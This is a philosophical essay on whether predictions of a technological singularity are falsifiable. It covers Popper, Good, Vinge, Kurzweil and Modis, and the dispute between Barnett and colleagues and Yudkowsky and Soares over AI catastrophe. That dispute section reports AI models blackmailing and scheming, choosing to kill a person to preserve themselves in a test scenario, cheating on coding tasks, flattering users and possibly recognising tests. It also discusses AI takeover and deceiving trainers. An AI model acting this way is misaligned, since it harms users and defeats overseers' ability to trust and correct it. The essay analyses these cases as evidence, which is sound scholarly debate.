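# Is a singularity prediction a scientific hypothesis or a forecast? Falsifiability and predictions about human history

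## What singularity predictions claim, and what it takes to refute a claim

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history, when technology, usually artificial intelligence that improves itself, changes human life so much that familiar patterns no longer hold. A singularity prediction is a claim that such a break will come. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) traces the modern use of the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of technical progress approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers proposed how the break would happen, and several predicted a date.

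Critics often say that singularity predictions are not scientific because nothing could ever show them to be wrong. They are applying a test that the philosopher Karl Popper proposed for scientific theories. He called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Popper had general theories in mind, such as the laws of physics, whereas a singularity prediction concerns one development in the history of one species. How well the test fits depends a good deal on exactly what the predictor claims.

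### The claim in its main versions

The mechanism comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He had already sketched the argument in a report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Once somebody designs a machine that is good enough, he wrote, people can put it to work designing an even better one, and at that point an explosion "will clearly occur". Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, states more explicitly than Good did that each generation of machines creates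 more intelligent machines in turn.

All of this is conditional, but the 1965 paper also gives rough odds on timing. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted both passages in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the paper that made the word "singularity" popular. He predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, and he based his forecast mainly on its steady improvement. He expected greater-than-human intelligence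 to speed up progress, including progress towards still greater intelligence, and to force people to discard their existing models of the world. Vinge also knew that the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. To make his own prediction more specific, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil changed the claim and made it far better known. Kurzweil (2005), *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the singularity as a future period in which technical change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In this version, humans merge with the machines rather than fall behind them. Kurzweil bases the prediction on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology, like any evolutionary process, grows exponentially, multiplying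 by a constant factor in each period instead of adding a constant amount. In his models, the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade. Counting each decade of the twenty-first century at the rate it reaches by its end, the century adds up to 20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, which matches his figure of about twenty thousand.

Such a curve does not single out a year. Kurzweil concedes that growth rates will "still be finite" throughout, but so extreme that history will appear to rupture, at least to people without enhancements. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the separate calculation behind his date of 2045. In his projection, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing. A year's new machines then supply 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations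 per second, his estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s $1,000 buys 10²⁶, so a year's new machines supply 10³⁵, a billion times the human total. Kurzweil chooses the later date because he thinks the computing power of the early 2030s does not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.

AI Impacts finds it unclear why the break should come at a billionfold increase, or why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. The objection seems right, and it affects how the prediction can be tested. Kurzweil said in WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* that a billionfold increase is such a profound transformation "that we call it a singularity". But hardware could reach that increase on schedule while human affairs carried on much as before. Whether the prediction would then have failed depends on whether "singularity" means the increase itself or a transformation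 of human affairs.

The earlier milestone, 2029, is also loosely defined. MIT Libraries (2011), summarising the book, gives it as the year the human brain will be reverse-engineered, while AI Impacts gives it as the year a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024, and its website says human minds will merge with AI "within the next two decades". According to The Digital Speaker's *AI's Grand Plan*, the sequel keeps both dates, with human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

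Eden, who has studied the singularity debate with the think tank Sapience Project since 2009, found that accounts disagree about causes, consequences and timescale, and about whether the singularity is an event or a period. But he concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has three components. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond human ones that ordinary measures of intelligence lose their meaning. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity. Discontinuity is a turning point in history beyond which people cannot foresee events. The superintelligence may belong to machines or to humans whose abilities technology has amplified, and Eden attributes much of the confusion in the debate to people mixing up the two.

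That finding depends on what counts as a "careful" account, which Eden decides. The three components are still useful because some can be true without the others. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, the step to superintelligence need not be more important than earlier steps in the growth of complexity. Suppose he is right, and superintelligence arrives in 2044 without a break in history. Somebody who had bet on a singularity by 2045 would have two of the three components, and whether they had won would be disputed.

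### What refutes what

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper based his criterion for science on a logical asymmetry. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. The claim is universal because it covers every swan at every place and time. Laws of nature have the same form, and one can rewrite each of them as a denial. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* restates the conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine". A single working perpetual motion machine would be a counterexample, a case that contradicts the general claim.

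Existential statements, by contrast, can be verified but not refuted. They claim that something exists or will occur at some place or time, without limiting where or when. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". Finding one unicorn would verify the statement, but refuting it would require searching the whole world, past and future included, which nobody can do.

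Popper treated purely existential statements as unempirical because observation can verify them but never refute them. The reverse is true of universal claims, so logic alone doesn't settle which kind should count as empirical, and Popper acknowledged that he was making a decision. The forum thread *Karl Popper summoning demons* reproduces a passage in which he grants that he could easily widen his criterion to admit claims that observation might verify. He refused because the wider criterion would also admit the claim that there is a spell which summons the devil.

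The refusal covers only existential statements that stand alone. Popper contrasted them with the case of hafnium, element 72, which chemists sought in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. "There is such an element" becomes part of something people can test when it belongs to a theory that predicts what to look for. A time limit can also make a statement testable. No observation can refute "Every human being dies at some time", since even the oldest person alive may die tomorrow, but one person aged 151 would refute "Every human being dies within 150 years of birth".

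Refutation is also harder in practice than in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Popper allowed scientists to need more than one conflicting observation before giving up a theory, because an observation may be biased or a measurement faulty. But he asked them to agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation. Singularity predictions rarely come with such an agreement. Vinge partly provided a test when he tried to imagine the symptoms of a world in which no singularity was on its way. He said that hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

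### Five forms of the claim

A hypothesis is a general claim about how things work, which people test by checking what it implies in many cases. A forecast is a claim, often with a probability, about what will happen in one particular course of events. Singularity claims include both, and how evidence bears on them depends on their logical form.

| Form | Example | What would verify it | What would refute it |
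|---|---|---|---|
| Law | "Technical progress always accelerates" | Nothing: no finite record covers every period | One period in which progress, on an agreed measure, does not accelerate |
| Undated claim | "There will be a singularity" | A singularity | Nothing, while human history goes on |
| Dated claim | "There will be a singularity by 2045" | A singularity before the end of 2045 | The end of 2045 without a singularity |
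| Conditional claim | "If machines can improve their own design, an intelligence explosion will follow" | For a single case, the condition and then the explosion; for a general rule, nothing | The condition, and no explosion within an agreed time |
| Probability | "30% by 2045" | Neither outcome by itself | Neither outcome by itself |

The law looks like the most scientific of the five claims, and it comes closest to meeting Popper's criterion. Its weak point is the phrase "on an agreed measure". Eden lists quantities in which different authors have found acceleration, including intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic growth, and the flow of energy through a system. If one of these stalls, a defender of the law can point to another, so a critic must first get the defender to choose one. Even if the law were true, it would not establish that a singularity will occur, as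 Chaisson's position shows.

The dated claim is falsifiable, because 2045 could pass without a singularity. It has the same form as what Popper called basic statements, "There is an X at Y", which scientists use to test theories. But being falsifiable does little to help the claim's defenders, since a wild guess with a date attached is just as falsifiable. Popper also required that different people be able to check a basic statement, and it is far from obvious that they could agree on whether a singularity had happened.

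A conditional claim stays untested until its condition holds. Good's argument has been untested since 1959, if its condition is a machine that far surpasses every human intellect. A weaker condition, such as machines that contribute to the design of their successors, would allow an earlier test, but the claim would then need a time limit, which Good's sentence lacks. If ten years of machine-made improvements brought only steady progress, a defender could answer that the explosion had yet to start, which would turn the second half of the conditional into an undated claim. Vinge's claim that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" is harder to refute, because somebody would have to know both that a singularity was possible and that it would never come.

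When a prediction gives a probability, an outcome can count against it without contradicting it. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance has allowed that it may or may not happen, so judging the forecaster takes a record of many forecasts.

### Quarrels that change form

Disputes about the singularity usually mix these forms. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of AI predictions, has an entry titled *I. J. Good* that gives 2000 as his predicted date of arrival and marks the case closed, because the century ended without a machine that matched general human intelligence. The entry quotes his words "more probable than not" but scores him as if he had made an unqualified claim about the date. The outcome does count against Good's odds, but someone who put the chance at 55% would have expected to be wrong nearly half the time. The archive also describes Good's paper as the founding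 statement of the intelligence explosion. That part of the paper is a conditional claim about what an ultraintelligent machine would do once it existed, and a late arrival is no evidence for or against it.

The same archive's page on Vinge, Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge*, treats his prediction as having expired in 2023, thirty years after the paper. This is partly fair, because he wrote "within thirty years", but he also gave 2030 as the outer edge of his range, and in October 2026 that year is still ahead. *Deep Dive* (2023), a forum post, also reads Vinge as predicting 2023, but it keeps the prediction open by mentioning that the singularity may already be here unnoticed and then moving on to the 2030 date. An unnoticed singularity is hard to reconcile with the definition, which includes discontinuity. If a defender allows for one, the lack of a visible singularity by the predicted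 date can no longer refute the claim.

Vinge's own writing makes it easy to slip between these claims. In the 1993 paper he gives a date range, later writes "maybe it won't happen at all", and later still presents the singularity as an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) presents it as one scenario among several, in which hardware keeps growing exponentially for long enough to create humanity's successors. An admirer and a critic can therefore both quote him accurately while arguing about different claims. Platt's complaint points to a related problem with dates. Each promise of AI "within thirty years" is refutable, but a community that renews the promise every few years in effect holds an undated belief. Vinge addressed this by naming calendar years, so people can now argue about whether he was wrong.

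### Halley's comet and the laws behind it

Science predicts single events as well as stating general laws. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return in late 1758 or early 1759. It returned in 1758, 16 years after his death. In *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, Ćirković and Walker (2021) credit the episode with convincing the public of the new natural sciences' predictive power. Like "a singularity by 2045", Halley's prediction specified a single event and a time limit, so it could be clearly refuted.

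Halley's prediction differs because it rested on the laws of motion and gravitation as well as the comet's past returns. The returns alone could not have given a precise date, since the comet's orbital period has varied between 74 and 79 years over roughly the last thousand years, as Ćirković and Walker note. Astronomers now predict that the comet will next be closest to the Sun on 28 July 2061. They calculate this date from the pull of the Sun and other bodies in the solar system, along with smaller forces that act on the comet's nucleus when it is near the Sun. Their models also rest on many observations of other astronomical objects. Nobody had reason to trust the laws of motion and gravitation for the comet until they had held for planets and moons, and they would still have held there if the comet had broken up before it returned.

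Even the prediction that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 assumes that nobody interferes with it. Ćirković and Walker argue that, despite better instruments, people should be less confident today about the 2061 return than astronomers in 1945 were about the 1986 return, because by 2061 more governments and private companies will be able to push a comet off course.

A singularity prediction has no comparable laws behind it. The nearest candidate is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which he supports with data on the growth of many technologies, electronic and biological. None of these cases shows growth leading to superintelligence and a break in history, as the prediction requires. Good's intelligence explosion likewise has no earlier ultraintelligent machine as a precedent. Popper, who denied that anyone can predict the course of history scientifically, would not have expected more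 historical study to supply the missing laws. Others see the lack of such laws as a reason to assign the prediction a probability, or to look for smaller claims within it that can be tested on other cases.

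## The view that singularity predictions are not science because nothing could refute them

Critics who call singularity predictions unscientific often mean that believers have no evidence, that their methods are careless, or that the word "singularity" has no clear meaning. Popper's criterion is instead whether a claim could be refuted, and a claim can be easy to refute even when the evidence and methods behind it are poor. For example, someone could predict without any basis that a singularity will transform all human life next Tuesday, and everyone would know by Wednesday that the prediction was false.

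### Imagination, extrapolation and faith

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2008 that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he applied the point to AI disasters, which he considers easy to imagine. He wants people to multiply the probabilities of all the steps a disaster requires. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This covers only one route to disaster, and other routes would add to the total probability. Pinker objects that little evidence supports these predictions, which leaves open whether anything could refute them.

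In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to the reasoning behind a forecast about devices that carry signals from a person's brain to a computer. People could send 2 bits a minute this way in 2002 and 40 four years later, and enthusiasts concluded that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann called this "mindless extrapolation" because it ignored how hard the user must concentrate to send each bit. He may well have been right about the reasoning, but the forecast included a speed and a year, so anybody could check it in 2020.

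Nordmann also doubts that technical progress is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and he thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have mattered much less. One reader replied with a long list of changes since about 1957, including personal computers, satellite navigation and magnetic resonance imaging. Nordmann offers one measure, the 80% fall in child mortality in industrialised countries during his grandmother's life, but someone who believes progress is accelerating would choose a different one.

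Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, comes closer to dismissing the whole subject. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he accuses Kurzweil and his followers of "some sort of pseudo-science" that lacks precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty. He then spends most of the paper testing their prediction against a rival of his own, which he could not do if their prediction were untestable.

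The rival is that growth which looks exponential is really the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off at a ceiling. Its simplest formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint this is almost the same as the exponential M·e^(α(t − t₀)). When growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by a proportion p/(1 − p). That is 11% when growth has reached a tenth of the ceiling, 15% at 13% of the ceiling, and 100% at the midpoint. Modis thinks most people would accept 15% as the point at which nobody can confuse the two. Before then, the same data fit a future of runaway growth and a future in which growth stops at perhaps seven times its present level or more. Anybody who infers a singularity from a rising curve has to deal with this.

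Modis also compared the two curves using his own list of milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet, which Kurzweil had used as evidence of acceleration. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Together, these imply that halving the gap between milestones doubles the change each one brings. The exponential curve put the next two milestones in 2009 and 2015, with a new one every six days by 2022. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078.

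The exponential curve seems to have failed, since world-changing events have not plausibly come every six days since 2022. But Modis had warned that its end point could easily be wrong by more than twenty years, and Kurzweil bases his date of 2045 on computing power, not on this curve. The choice of milestones is partly a matter of opinion. Modis admits that he supplied some of the dates, and he wonders whether recent events seem crowded together only because people remember them better. He also reports that the makers of the BBC programme *Horizon* found his earlier papers on the subject "too speculative".

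Other critics compare belief in the singularity with religion. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* rejects the suggestion that people should take the idea seriously because intelligent, successful people believe it. Some intelligent, successful people are Catholics or Buddhists, it replies, and their faith does not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. This answers the appeal to eminent believers, but a critic can go further and argue that anyone who believes in the singularity without a proof or good inductive evidence believes on faith, even if it arrives on time. But this objection is about the believer's reasons, so it has little force against someone who puts the chance at 10% and explains why.

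The complaint about meaning is more relevant to falsifiability. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value, as with 1/x when x = 0. A growth process can also have a singularity. Suppose a machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast, the successor takes one year to design the next, and so on. Infinitely many generations then fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. Physical limits would stop the series before that point, so nobody should expect to observe a literal singularity.

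If "singularity" is only a metaphor for enormous change, people have to decide how much change is enough. That vagueness makes a prediction easier to defend afterwards, but some cases would still be clear. If people in 2045 work, age and die much as they did in 2025, nobody could sensibly claim that a singularity has transformed human life.

### Predictions of catastrophe

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen similarly complained that people who warn that AI could destroy humanity offered no testable hypothesis. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, made this criticism in much more detail in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that future AIs trained with methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones, and that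 once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

This is a prediction of catastrophe, which is different from a singularity prediction. Humanity could survive an intelligence explosion unharmed, and an AI might kill everyone without one. Barnett and colleagues themselves expect AIs powerful enough to resist human control in some circumstances. They dispute what goals such AIs would have and whether people could correct them in time.

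They ask Yudkowsky and Soares to derive their predictions about superintelligence from a theory with evidence behind it. They agree that asking the two to produce a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. But a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should also make predictions about AIs that people can already examine. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. This is a sensible standard, and Halley's prediction met it because the laws behind the prediction had already held in other cases.

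It is less clear that Yudkowsky and Soares fail to meet this standard. In an online appendix, they list six kinds of behaviour that they say the theory of "alien drives" predicts. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and scheming. In a hypothetical scenario, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. A different Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks. The chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update, and chatbots have driven some users to delusion and suicide. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour, since Hitler himself was human, and that the list fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives.

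Barnett and colleagues' reply undercuts their charge that the theory of alien drives is unfalsifiable. If the behaviour of present models can favour human drives over alien ones, then the theory has consequences for present models. They also say that the theory would most naturally lead people to expect AIs to plot to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing so. An unfalsifiable theory is compatible with every observation, so it is hard to see how the same version of the theory could be both unfalsifiable and wrong on the evidence.

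Barnett and colleagues' charge makes more sense as a complaint about how people have defended the theory. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, yet have always maintained that the new evidence was compatible with their views. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the two reinterpreted their earlier claims or had made them too vague to begin with. Only vagueness would have made the claims untestable, because a clear claim that its author later reinterprets was testable and may already have failed.

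### What friendly behaviour can show

Yudkowsky and Soares discount the friendliness of chatbots because companies trained the models to sound friendly, so a model would sound friendly whatever its aims were. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The co-worker may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but the poisoning explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

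Writing the argument in terms of odds shows where the two sides part. The odds that an AI is secretly hostile, after some observation, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(observation | hostile) / P(observation | friendly)

If a hostile AI would act just as kindly as a friendly one, this ratio is 1, and people's conclusions depend entirely on the odds they started with. The starting odds that a co-worker's cookies are poisoned are tiny, since people have long experience of co-workers and hardly any have turned out to be poisoners. Yudkowsky and Soares start with high odds that an AI is hostile, because they think most of the goals that could make an AI act friendly would have terrible results if a very powerful AI pursued them. The cookie example illustrates this disagreement about the starting odds but doesn't settle it.

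Friendly behaviour would be stronger evidence against hostility if hostile AIs sometimes revealed their hostility by mistake. Suppose a hostile model did this in one conversation in a million. With ten million conversations a day, people could expect about ten such mistakes a day, and a month without any would be strong evidence against hostility. A defender of the theory would have to say that the mistakes are much rarer, or that the models have no reason to plot yet.

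S.K., who answered Barnett and colleagues line by line on the forum LessWrong, takes the second course. S.K. argues that no known model could live independently of people or take over from them, so a model that tried would gain nothing, and that the best models can probably tell when people are testing them. Both points are plausible, but together they explain away most of the observations that could count against the theory in time to matter.

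S.K. also claims that present AIs learn to pursue simple proxies, which are things that correlated with reward in training but that the developers did not necessarily want. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users, although OpenAI's specification for its models ruled this out. It also developed an obsession with spirals, which S.K. considers an alien drive because people struggle to explain it. If the claim is right, other models should also have aims that nobody intended, and researchers could test for this.

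Later, however, S.K. supposes for the sake of argument that AIs have human drives, and suggests that making them safe could still be as hard as it would have been to stop Germans from embracing Nazism. S.K. can consistently argue that either kind of drive would be dangerous, since a conclusion can have two independent supports. But this means that Barnett and colleagues could prove their whole case about alien drives without refuting the prediction of catastrophe.

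### One try or many

The theory is hard to test partly because of what Yudkowsky and Soares think will happen. They divide the future into a period before an AI is able to kill everyone and a period after. Engineers can test their safety methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive the decisive test to learn from it.

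Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between agents that are powerless and agents that can take over the world. Most technologies develop gradually, and there is a wide range between those extremes. Microsoft, in their example, is in between, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through the same range, which will give people time to notice and correct problems. They argue that this is already happening, because OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released them, watched for problems and fixed them. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared AIs to enslaved dragons, which would turn on their keepers at maturity however quickly they grew up. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody can know whether they would do this.

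So whether anyone can test the theory in time depends on the factual question of whether the behaviour of weaker AIs is a good guide to that of much stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues assume that it is when they fault the theory for lacking evidence from present models. They may be right, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption.

Readers of the essay by Barnett and colleagues disagreed on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether arguments of this kind need any empirical evidence. One said that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, this reader argued, a superhuman AI might think of it too, even if current models cannot. The same reader complained that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour, critics dismiss the experiment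 as artificial. A deduction can be valid without an experiment, but its conclusion is only as secure as its premises, and the premise that a highly capable AI would want to deceive its trainers is an empirical claim about how training works.

### The sceptic's own prediction

A prediction that nothing could refute may still be true. Popper proposed his criterion to separate empirical science from other kinds of thought, and he did not regard everything outside science as false or meaningless. If a singularity prediction is unfalsifiable, that is no reason to disbelieve it. Nor is it a reason to believe it, since the claim that some spell can summon the devil is also unfalsifiable.

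The claim that there will never be a singularity is also a prediction. By Popper's criterion it is better than the undated claim that one will come, because a singularity would refute it. But this is a poor reason to believe it. "Nobody will ever cure Alzheimer's disease" is falsifiable and "somebody will cure it one day" is not, and no medical researcher would choose between them on that basis. If both claims have a deadline, both can be refuted. Pinker's 2008 point does not depend on any such prediction, because he was only denying that an imagined future is evidence. Modis, however, does predict that no singularity of Kurzweil's kind will happen this century, so he has to defend that prediction on other grounds.

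Two theories can each be testable against a third even when the evidence cannot yet decide between them. Yudkowsky and Soares offered their six kinds of behaviour as evidence against the view that it is easy to make AIs nice. Blackmail and cheating do count against that view, although Barnett and colleagues stress that harmful behaviour is rare, and the rarer it is, the less it counts. The same behaviour is much weaker evidence that AIs have alien drives rather than human ones, because people blackmail and cheat too. If the two theories do differ only about what superintelligence will do, neither side can use the lack of a test as an argument against the other.

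### Whether falsifiability is the right standard

Philosophers have also questioned whether falsifiability can separate science from non-science in the way these critics want. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis alone. To derive an observable result, a scientist also needs auxiliary assumptions, for example about the instruments or the surrounding conditions. If the result fails to appear, the scientist can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument in 1951 and held that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

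The prediction that AIs will plot against people follows from the theory of alien drives only with the added assumption that they have something to gain by it. When no plots appear, S.K. gives up the assumption and keeps the theory. Scientists have sometimes been right to do the same. By the 1830s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws required. They rejected the assumption that no other planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Later in the century, some of them also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory of gravitation.

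The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed telling such cases apart by judging a whole research programme over time. A programme's supporters protect a hard core of central claims by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them succeed, as with Neptune. It is degenerating if they only accommodate known facts. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares "only ever explains data after the fact". This objection closely matches Lakatos's description of a degenerating programme, and it is better than simply calling the theory unfalsifiable.

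Defenders could also answer this objection. If AIs behave well only because they are too weak to gain from behaving badly, hostile behaviour should become more common as they become able to succeed, especially when they do not believe anyone is testing them. Defenders who committed to this in advance would have made the kind of new prediction Lakatos wanted. However, he set no deadline for a degenerating programme to recover, so his standard cannot settle the question quickly.

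In 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that the search for a dividing line between science and non-science had failed. He objected that falsifiability counts any crank theory, such as the theory that the Earth is flat, as science if its supporters make a claim that others can show to be false. He recommended dropping terms such as "pseudo-science" and asking how well the evidence supports each belief. Other philosophers still defend some version of the distinction.

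Barnett and colleagues also say that belief in a flat Earth is false but not theological, because it starts from observations. Yudkowsky and Soares, they say, instead reason at length about ideal beings that do not exist and end with a choice between salvation and extinction. If Laudan is right, the comparison with theology adds nothing to the complaint that the evidence is missing.

That complaint is the most serious version of the charge, and it does not depend on Popper. Anyone who claims to know what a future superintelligence will do should be able to say what their theory implies about existing AIs, and whether those implications have proved true. A singularity prediction is irrefutable only when the predictor gives no date or will not say what would count as a singularity.

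## The view that the course of history cannot be predicted scientifically

Events can refute a singularity prediction that has a date and a clear definition. But Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of human history by scientific methods, however precisely they word the prediction.

Popper's main target was Marxism, whose followers claimed to have found the laws by which capitalism would give way to socialism. *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957, calls the general error "historicism". Historians usually use the word differently, but Popper meant the belief that social science should aim mainly to predict history and can do so by finding the laws, patterns or trends behind it. Kurzweil came very close to this when he studied the past, announced a law of accelerating returns and used it to predict the middle of the twenty-first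 century.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can use scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history either, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. In his view, there could therefore be no theory of history that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.

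Believers in the singularity can hardly dispute the first premise, because the event they predict depends on inventions that nobody has made yet. Popper thought the second premise was convincing in itself, since people "cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, uses the internet as an example. If somebody in 1957 had understood what the internet would be and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

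Popper also had a more formal proof, which he published in *The Open Universe* (1982) and partly credited to a conversation with, or letter from, the mathematician Alan Turing. Its conclusion is that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To predict the results it will reach tomorrow, a machine would have to do the same work first, and it would finish too late for its answer to count as a prediction. Popper applied the same reasoning to a whole society of predictors. He needed this step because one person can often predict what another will learn. A teacher knows roughly what her pupils will know by the summer, but there is nobody outside humanity who could predict what humanity as a whole will learn.

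The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took up the argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the predictor describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. That description invents the wheel, so its invention is no longer in the future. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept.

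He thought human affairs were unpredictable for other reasons too. People cannot predict their own future decisions, they try to mislead one another as players do in a game, and trivial accidents can have large effects. These reasons would still apply even if scientists knew exactly how to build a superintelligent machine, since companies and governments would have to decide whether to build it.

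The story of the wheel rules out only predictions that describe the invention itself. Someone in the Stone Age who had no idea of a wheel could still have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Good's ultraintelligent machine is more like the easier way to move loads, because he defined it by what it could do. Similarly, a beginner at chess can predict that a champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves.

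Some people have shown such foresight. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Bohr's work on hafnium is another case.

A Mises Wire article makes a different objection to Popper's proof, that its claim about future knowledge is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has any of it now. But the definition does not show that there will be any future knowledge, let alone that it will change the course of history. Similarly, a professor could truthfully tell his class that they cannot know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know, but this would not show that the exam contains any such questions.

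This criticism seems right, although it weakens Popper's claim to have proved his conclusion by logic more than it weakens the conclusion itself. Past generations failed to foresee many important discoveries, and Mises Wire accepts that the same will probably be true of ours. But that is an inductive argument, so it allows for exceptions. A defender of Popper could reply that an unforeseen discovery might always prevent the predicted event. That is true, so nobody should be certain that a singularity will come, but it does not rule out having good reasons to expect one.

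Predicting how fast a field will advance is also different from predicting what it will discover. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling every year for a decade, from about 64 to about 65,000. The industry came fairly close to his prediction, though he could not have described most of the inventions this would take. In 1975 he lowered the expected pace to a doubling every two years.

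The rate of discovery can be easier to predict than a single discovery because many small successes average out. Suppose a hundred teams work independently, and each has a 10% chance of making a small improvement in a given year. The number that succeed will average ten and usually fall between 4 and 16. A single breakthrough with a 10% chance each year might come in the first year, but there is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that it will take more than twenty. People who think superintelligence needs mainly more computing power and many small improvements can therefore hope to predict roughly when it will arrive. Popper's argument is much stronger if superintelligence needs an idea that nobody has had.

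### Whether accelerating returns are a law

Popper distinguished laws, which hold at every time and place, from trends, which are directions in which something has moved for a while. The statement that a population has grown for three centuries describes the past and implies nothing about the fourth. Trends depend on conditions and may stop when those conditions change. Popper thought the central mistake of historicists was to treat a favourite trend as if it depended on no conditions. He accused them of a poverty of imagination because they could not imagine what would end the trend.

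By this standard, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a trend. His data show how particular technologies have grown, and no law of nature prevents that growth from stopping. It could, for example, follow the S-curve that Modis proposed. Kurzweil answers that when one technology approaches its ceiling, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. That has happened, but anyone who says that engineers will always find a successor in time is predicting future knowledge, which Popper said nobody could do scientifically.

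Popper had no objection to trends that people can explain. If a trend follows from laws together with certain conditions, people know which conditions to watch. Kurzweil does offer an explanation, which is that people use the tools from one stage of technology to build the tools of the next. This is plausible, but it does not guarantee exponential growth. Suppose that technological capability C grows at the rate

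dC/dt = kCʳ

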